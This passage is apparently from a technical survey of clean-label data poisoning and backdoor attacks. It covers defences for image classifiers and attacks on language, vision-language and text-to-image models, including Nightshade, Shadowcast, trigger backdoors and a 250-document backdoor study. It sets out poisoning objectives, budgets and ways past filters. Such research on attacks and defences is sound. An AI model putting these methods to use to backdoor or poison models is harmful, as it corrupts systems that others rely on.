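| Sleeper Agent, Liu and colleagues | 83.48% | 13.14% | 21.6 points |

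An attacker who knows about the defence adds the same kind of noise while crafting the poisons, which takes little extra effort. Differentially private training needs no trusted data and took about as long as Friendly Noise in Liu and colleagues' test. Its main drawback is lower accuracy, which Geiping and colleagues expect to be a greater problem on ImageNet.

### Comparing images at every depth

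Deep k-NN uses only the features just before the final classifier. De Gaspari and colleagues instead compare images at many layers of a pretrained network. At each normalisation layer, they record the mean and variance of every channel, which is a grid of responses to one learned pattern. They do the same for each class as a whole, including any poisons in it. The distance between an image x and a class y is

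d(x, y) = Σᵢ γᵢ[β D(μᵢ(x), μᵢ(y)) + (1 − β) D(σᵢ²(x), σᵢ²(y))]

μᵢ and σᵢ² are the lists of means and variances at layer i, D is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and γᵢ and β are weights. The filter discards an image if the closest class is not the one on its label.

In their main test, the victims trained a final layer on 50 CIFAR-10 images per class. The attacker wanted a frog classified as a ship and had a budget of 14%. The table shows how often attacks that had worked on undefended victims still succeeded, averaged over four architectures. Spectral Signatures is the older filter that also failed to find Checkerboard's poisons.

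| Attack | Deep k-NN | Spectral Signatures | De Gaspari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8.39% | 2.87% | 2.90% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 66.05% | 55.37% | 4.17% |
| Gradient matching | 47.73% | 66.04% | 3.95% |

The new filter cost less than 0.1 points of accuracy. Spectral Signatures cost between 4.5 and 25 points, depending on the attack.

The poisoning budget probably explains much of Deep k-NN's failure. At 14% of 500 images, there were 70 poisons and only 50 real frogs to outvote them. Feature-collision poisons were more spread out, so fewer of them may have been among each other's nearest neighbours.

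In this test, the filter also found gradient-matching poisons, which overlapped almost exactly with images of the target's class. This need not contradict Geiping and colleagues' finding, because they trained their victim models from scratch. With a frozen extractor, a poison that matches the target's gradient also resembles the target in feature space.

Some poisons looked like clean images of their own class, but most of these had failed as poisons. An attacker might therefore have to accept a less effective attack to avoid detection. De Gaspari and colleagues did not report an adaptive attack that would test this. They used only one pair of classes, although the results were similar when they pretrained the extractor on a different dataset.

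The victim needs a trustworthy pretrained network but no verified images, and the method does not yet work for training from scratch. De Gaspari and colleagues give no running times, but the calculation needs only one pass through the network per image, so it should be quick on a small dataset.

### Using a few known poisons

*SAGE* assumes that an expert has already confirmed a few training images as clean or poisoned. The default for CIFAR-10 is two clean images from each class and two poisons. The victim trains an extractor on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to give images of the same class similar features. It then estimates the probability that an image x is a poison by comparing it with the verified images:

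p(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ exp(τ s(x, xⱼ)) / Σⱼ exp(τ s(x, xⱼ))

Here vⱼ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, s is the cosine similarity of two images' features, and τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. The filter removes x if p(x) is at least ½.

Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.3 to each of the 20 clean examples. If its similarity to both known poisons is 0.6, p(x) is about 0.83 and the filter removes it. If that similarity is 0.4, p(x) is about 0.27 and the filter keeps it.

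The paper compares SAGE with Deep k-NN and with EPIC, the method from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, which drops images whose gradients are isolated from the others during training. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and a bound of 16/255:

| Attack | Defence | Attack success rate | Poisons removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | none | 25% | – | – |
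| Feature collision | SAGE | 0% | 497 | 272 |
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN | 10% | 85 | 188 |
| Feature collision | EPIC | 0% | 454 | 8,736 |
| Bullseye Polytope | none | 100% | – | – |
| Bullseye Polytope | SAGE | 0% | 496 | 336 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Deep k-NN | 0% | 176 | 188 |
| Bullseye Polytope | EPIC | 15% | 481 | 8,756 |
| Gradient matching | none | 95% | – | – |
| Gradient matching | SAGE | 5% | 480 | 417 |
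| Gradient matching | Deep k-NN | 10% | 39 | 186 |
| Gradient matching | EPIC | 5% | 60 | 20,115 |

SAGE clearly found the most poisons, but the success rates are harder to interpret. Deep k-NN removed only 39 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10%. Accuracy also fell, from about 95% to 90%, which is too large a loss to come from removing only 225 of 50,000 images. The defended networks may have been trained differently from the undefended ones, in which case some of the protection attributed to the filters may come from the change in training. The number of poisons removed is therefore better evidence of a filter's effectiveness than the attack's success rate is.

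SAGE reduced accuracy by 0.3 to 2 points in transfer learning and by about 5 points in training from scratch. Training the extractor took half an hour, and filtering CIFAR-10 took four minutes. On TinyImageNet, SAGE detected only 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons, but this reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10% without any loss of accuracy.

#### Where the known poisons come from

Two verified poisons may be hard to obtain. At a budget of 1%, an inspector who recognises every poison would need to check about 200 random images to find two. *SAGE* cites a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons with altered features and correct labels. At that rate, an inspector would need to check about 1,400 images. A victim investigating a known attack may find two poisons more easily.

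The verified clean images should cover all classes. When the researchers chose them at random without balancing the classes, the filter removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, several times as many as with a balanced set. They did not test what happens if an inspector mistakes a poison for a clean image.

The paper discusses adaptive attacks but does not test any. An attacker would not know which images the expert had verified, but could make the poisons less similar to one another, so that two known poisons would reveal little about the rest. This might also make the poisons less effective.

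### Tracing poisons after an error

*PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, 2026) starts from a misclassified image and looks for the poisons responsible. If a model has labelled a bird "dog", the method takes the training images labelled "dog" whose features are closest to the bird's. It divides them into two clusters and flags the cluster whose centre is closer to the bird. Bullseye Polytope places the average of its poisons' features at the target's features, so the poisons should be in that cluster.

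Abomakhleb and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, 99% of the images the method flagged were poisons and that it found 95% of all poisons. These figures are for 25 neighbours and a perturbation bound of about 51/255, more than six times the usual 8/255.

Inconsistencies in the paper make its results hard to trust. The equations select the cluster closer to the target, as described above, but the printed algorithm selects the one further away. The paper also reports that poisoning lowered test accuracy to 36.7% and that cleaning restored it to 98.2%. A targeted attack normally leaves test accuracy almost unchanged, so something else must have affected the 36.7% figure.

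The method needs only the model's features and a simple clustering step, though the paper gives no running times. It requires no verified clean data, but someone must first notice the misclassification and suspect poisoning. The victim must then retrain the model without the flagged images. Abomakhleb and colleagues tested the method only against Bullseye Polytope and did not try an adaptive attack.

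### Are cheaper attacks easier to catch?

An attack's computing time does not reliably predict how easily a defender can find its poisons. The Deep k-NN filter removed every poison made by Convex Polytope, which can take hours per target, but it misses most of those made by gradient matching, which can take only minutes.

*SAGE* tested defences against Narcissus and three backdoors with fixed triggers. Narcissus, which required more optimisation, was easier to detect. Activation Clustering, an older filter, splits the examples in each class into two groups by their features and removes the smaller group.

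| Trigger | No defence | Activation Clustering | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus (optimised) | 91.2% | 4.3% | 13.1% |
| Corner patch | 89.7% | 89.2% | 27.2% |
| Faint overlay | 93.8% | 93.8% | 46.2% |
| Sine wave | 93.7% | 93.8% | 34.0% |

The Narcissus trigger is designed to strongly affect a network's features, which may be why the triggered images formed a separate group. Another filter, FLARE, reduced the success rates of all four attacks to about 10% or less, but the resulting victim models were only 46% to 55% accurate.

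An attack that is hard to detect can still be easy to disrupt. Checkerboard got past most published defences, but JPEG compression stopped its original pattern.

Attacks that need little compute are also easier to adapt to a defence. Gradient matching's success rate against four-way mixup rose from 5% to 55% when the attacker trained the surrogate with the same augmentation, and this required training only one network. Adapting an attack that requires dozens of surrogates would take more compute.

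## Text models and image–text models

Most of the attacks described so far alter images that each have one label from a fixed list. Models that write text or generate pictures learn from answers and captions instead. An answer or caption can be partly right, so researchers have had to redefine "clean-label", and their definitions differ.

### Clean labels without classes

Instruction tuning trains a language model on pairs of instructions and answers, so the answer serves as the label. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) counts a poison as clean-label if its answer is meaningful and grammatical. This requirement is weak because an answer that promotes a product can meet it without being what a careful reviewer would have written.

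For image–text pairs, *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) requires the caption to match the picture. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also requires the attacker to change only the picture and leave the existing text unchanged. It classifies Shadowcast as a dirty-label attack because Shadowcast's poisons have newly written captions. However, a reviewer who sees only the finished pair would find nothing wrong with it, so Shadowcast is clean-label in the sense used for image classifiers. The stricter rule matters when someone other than the attacker writes the captions.

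### Altering text one word at a time

An attacker can brighten a pixel by one level, but text has no equally small changes. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. No token lies halfway between "good" and "bad", and replacing a token often changes the meaning of the sentence. The perturbation bound for images therefore has no direct equivalent in text, and an attacker cannot apply gradient descent to the tokens themselves.

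Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, wanted a sentiment classifier to label negative sentences "positive" if they mentioned a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond: No Time to Die". They required that no poison contain any of the phrase's tokens, so that the victim couldn't find the poisons by searching for the phrase.

Like MetaPoison, their attack replaces the victim's training run with a short look ahead, in this case a single step. The attacker computes how the adversarial loss after that step depends on the poison, averaging over different batches and several surrogates. The model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, so the loss has a gradient g with respect to the embedding e at each position. Replacing that token with one whose embedding is e′ changes the adversarial loss by approximately

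(e′ − e)·g

This estimate is reliable only for small changes, and two tokens' embeddings can be far apart. The attack therefore uses the estimate to pick 50 candidate tokens, calculates the actual adversarial loss for each, and keeps the best. It starts with negative sentences that contain the phrase and are labeled "positive", and repeats these steps until it has replaced every token of the phrase.

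Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model on 67,439 sentiment examples plus the poisons. With 50 concealed poisons, the model labelled 49% of negative test sentences about the film "positive". With 50 poisons that openly contained the phrase, it labelled 100% of them "positive". Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. Concealed poisons worked less often on other tasks. After training on 150 of them, a dialogue model wrote negative text about the iPhone nearly 20% of the time. With up to 150 concealed poisons, a translation model turned the German for "iced coffee" into "hot coffee" in just over 40% of cases, compared with 100% for more than 30 open ones.

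Both kinds of poison had wrong labels, so the gap between 49% and 100% comes from hiding the phrase, not from using correct labels. One concealed poison, labelled "positive", ends with "is a big fat waste of time". A person checking the data would notice the wrong label, and probably the garbled grammar too. An automatic search for unusual language was less effective. When Wallace and colleagues ranked the training examples by how improbable they were under a language model, the top 622 included only 18 of the 50 poisons, because many genuine reviews were also unusual.

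#### Gradient matching with blended words

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) adapts gradient matching to language model pretraining. It replaces each token in a poison with a set of probabilities over the vocabulary, and gives the model the corresponding weighted average of embeddings. The attacker can then adjust these probabilities gradually until the poison's training gradient points in nearly the same direction as a secret text's gradient. To produce the final poison, the attacker samples ordinary tokens from the probabilities.

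The purpose was to let the owner of a dataset detect whether someone had trained a model on it. The owner gives the model a secret prompt and checks whether a secret response, which never appears in the data, is among its most probable continuations. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a randomly chosen token has about a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20. Poisons making up less than 0.005% of the training tokens were enough for detection. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the probability of an equally good match without poisoning was about 10⁻⁵⁵. This result is strong evidence that the poisons had an effect, but checking the most probable continuations is a weaker test than requiring the model to write the response.

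Bouaziz and colleagues showed that gradient matching can work on text. Their poisons also worked on models of other sizes that used the same tokens, and poisons made with larger surrogates worked better. However, the poisons were unreadable strings of words, and a standard quality filter flagged every one. The attacker must also train a language model first.

### Choosing sentences instead of altering them

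Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, considered second derivatives impractical for models with more than 10 billion parameters. Their attack searches for suitable sentences in existing datasets, after replacing the names in them with the trigger phrase. To decide which sentences would make the best poisons, they imagine a much simpler victim, a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and adds up a weight for each word or short phrase:

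p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Here p is the probability of "positive", xᵢ is the number of times phrase i occurs, wᵢ is its weight, and σ converts the sum into a probability. When the label is "positive", the gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger's weight is

−x_T(1 − p)

where x_T is the number of times the trigger occurs. A sentence that mentions it three times and has p = 0.2 gives a gradient of −2.4. A sentence that mentions it once and has p = 0.9 gives −0.1, so training on it raises the trigger's weight much less. The attack therefore ranks sentences by

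score(x) = Norm(count(x)) − Norm(p(x))

where count(x) is the number of mentions and Norm rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1. In practice, p comes from a real language model. Scoring a sentence takes one prediction and no gradients.

As with image backdoors, the factor 1 − p makes most correctly labelled examples weak poisons. Many of the highest-scoring "positive" sentences were mislabelled in the original datasets. Wan and colleagues removed these by hand, which often left only mildly positive sentences.

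They trained models on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets and tested them on 13 other tasks, such as detecting threats and judging product reviews. The table shows how often the models gave a positive answer for negative text that mentioned James Bond:

| Poisons | Labels | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | wrong | 92.8% |
| 100 | correct | 55.6% |
| 200 | correct | 71.6% |
| 400 | correct | 77.6% |

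Using 400 correctly labelled poisons was less effective than using 100 mislabelled ones. Model size also affected the results. With correctly labelled poisons, a model with 770 million parameters had a misclassification rate of only 24.8%.

How much the scoring helped is less clear. Wan and colleagues compared scoring with random selection only for mislabelled poisons. Scoring raised the misclassification rate on toxicity tasks from 37.7% to 70.7%, but lowered it on sentiment tasks from 83.8% to 69.2%.

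*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) also found that backdoor attacks need more poisoned data when the labels are correct. On a small language model, clean-label attacks had to poison at least 5% of the training data, while attacks with wrong labels worked with much less.

### Nightshade

Text-to-image models learn from captioned pictures, and an attacker can still make small changes to the pictures' pixels. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) used feature collision to make such models draw the wrong thing, so a poisoned model asked for a dog might draw a cat.

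The attacker starts with real photographs of dogs and captions that mention dogs, and asks an existing image generator for "a photo of cat" to get typical cat pictures. The attack then alters each dog photograph x to solve

minimise over δ: ‖F(x + δ) − F(x_a)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − 0.07, 0)

F is the image feature extractor of a text-to-image model, x_a is a cat picture, and LPIPS is a learned measure of how different the original and altered photographs look to a person. The second term is zero if the visible change stays within the limit. A person still sees a dog with a fitting caption, but training teaches the model to associate the word "dog" with cat features. Generating each poisoned image took an average of 94 seconds on one graphics card, so a hundred would take about 2.6 hours.

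Shan and colleagues attacked one model trained from scratch on a million captioned pictures and three pretrained models, which they trained further on 100,000 new pairs. They generated 1,000 pictures of the attacked concept with each poisoned model. They counted the attack as successful on a picture if an automatic classifier assigned it to any other concept, which is easier to achieve than producing the attacker's chosen concept. The classifier misassigned less than 8% of the pictures from clean models. The attack success rate was 70–80% with 50 poisons and above 84% with 200. Shan and colleagues also found the attack effective in a separate study with 185 participants, where a picture counted as a success if a person rated it a poor match for the prompt.

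#### Fewer poisons than a mislabelled attack

Nightshade, which uses correct captions, needed about 100 poisons, while a simpler attack that paired dog captions with unaltered cat pictures needed 500 to 1,000. This seems to contradict the usual finding that correct labels weaken an attack, but Nightshade's poisons were also more carefully selected. They used captions focused on the attacked concept and typical cat pictures, so they pushed training in a more consistent direction. The comparison does not separate the effect of this selection from the effect of correct captions.

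#### Unseen models

Shan and colleagues also made poisons with one model and tested them on the others, using 200 poisons each time:

| Attacker's model | Victim: trained from scratch | Victim: Stable Diffusion 2 | Victim: SDXL | Victim: DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| SDXL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
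| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

Nightshade's success rate on unfamiliar models was far higher than the 7% that feature collision achieved in the black-box benchmark for image classifiers, but the goals differed. An attack in the benchmark had to make one particular photograph receive one particular wrong label, whereas Nightshade only had to spoil pictures of a concept.

#### How the number of poisons grows

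Shan and colleagues argue that attacks can succeed with few poisons because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of most things. In a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the concepts they counted each appeared in less than 0.04% of captions.

For the model trained from scratch, the number of poisons needed rose in proportion to the clean data about the concept and averaged about 2% of it. The pretrained models had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pairs, and 2% of that is nearly 20,000, but a hundred poisons were enough because the attack took place during a much smaller update. If the same proportion holds for larger datasets, poisoning a large model trained from scratch would take thousands of poisons for a common concept.

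According to *SAGE*, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million pictures, by buying expired web domains that the dataset links to. That share is about 40,000 pictures.

Attacks on one concept also affected related ones, so poisoning "dog" spoiled generated pictures of puppies. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each damaged SDXL's output in general, but this took 25,000 poisoned pictures, a quarter of the number of clean pairs in the update.

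#### Filters and use by artists

Filters that check whether a caption fits its picture caught 89% of the mislabelled poisons but only 47% of Nightshade's, while wrongly flagging 10% of clean pairs. Removing the flagged pictures lowered Nightshade's success rate by less than four percentage points. Replacing every caption with a machine-written one lowered it by less than six points, because the captioning model usually still recognised the picture's original subject.

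Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as a tool for artists who want to discourage companies from training on their work without permission. People downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days.

### Shadowcast

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. In Shadowcast, the attacker wants such a model to describe one thing as another, for example to identify photographs of Donald Trump as Joe Biden. The attacker takes photographs of Biden, writes captions that name him, and alters the pixels by at most 8/255 so that each picture's features resemble those of a photograph of Trump. Training then associates Trump's features with Biden's name.

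The victim usually trains the language part of an image–text model and leaves the image encoder frozen. Feature collision works best in this setting.

Xu, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 3,500 clean pairs plus the poisons. They tested it on 200 new photographs per task and counted an answer as a success if it named the attacker's concept and not the real one. With 30 poisons, success rates exceeded 60%. With 50, they were above 95% for Trump and Biden, and above 80% for making the model mistake a car's engine warning light for its low-fuel light. Shadowcast therefore works on photographs the attacker has never seen, unlike a targeted attack on a classifier.

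Other poisons made the model describe junk food as healthy, or video games as good for children's physical health. Another language model judged these answers and agreed with human judges 99% of the time. The video-game result overstates the poison's effect, because the clean model already gave the attacker's answer for about half of the pictures.

To test whether poisons transfer between models, Xu, Yao and colleagues made them with two other vision-language models and used them against LLaVA-1.5. The attack was weaker but generally still worked, and more poisons usually helped. The exception was the junk-food task with poisons from one of the two models. JPEG compression of the training images stopped the attack in only one of the four tasks. They did not test defences that filter the training data.

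### Tests on newer models

Few published tests seem to cover clean-label methods on recent models. Guo and colleagues tested four vision-language models of about 7 billion parameters, including Qwen-2.5-VL. The attacker wanted the models to mention a dog instead of a person whenever a picture contained a faint trigger pattern, and poisoned 5% of the training data. The table gives the range of success rates across the four models and two tasks, captioning and answering questions:

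| Attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Four attacks with mismatched text | 88–95% |
| CBV | 84–88% |
| Shadowcast | 56–66% |
| Five clean-label attacks designed for image or video classifiers | 5–15% |

CBV uses a diffusion model to redraw part of each picture so that its features resemble those of a picture with the trigger. It does not limit how much each pixel can change, but the result is meant to look natural. Making one poisoned picture took about 29 seconds, compared with more than three minutes for the other clean-label attacks that Guo and colleagues timed.

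The five older attacks, which include Narcissus and Sleeper Agent, did badly. Guo and colleagues suggest that poisons designed to carry information about a class are too simple for a model that describes whole scenes. But some of the gap may come from their settings, because they ran every competing attack with 300 optimisation steps, whereas Shadowcast's paper used 2,000.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisons the written reasoning in training examples to change a model's answers on unrelated tasks. To judge whether an example with written reasoning is clean, a reviewer would need to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, because the model learns to imitate both.

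### A near-constant number of documents

The poisoning budget is a separate question from how the attacker makes the poisons. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested. They trained 72 models from scratch, three for each combination of model size, amount of clean text and number of poisons.

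Each poison began with a passage from a real document, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These were not clean-label poisons, and the attack required no optimisation, so the result is evidence about the poison budget but not about how well the heuristics work on language models.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. These poisoned examples were visible too, because they contained harmful answers.

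Nightshade, by contrast, needed more poisons as the clean data about a concept grew. This is probably because every ordinary picture of a dog counteracts an attack on that concept, while ordinary documents rarely contain a backdoor's trigger phrase and so do little to change the model's response to it. Further training on clean text did gradually weaken one backdoor that Souly and colleagues had planted to make a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that developers normally apply before release.
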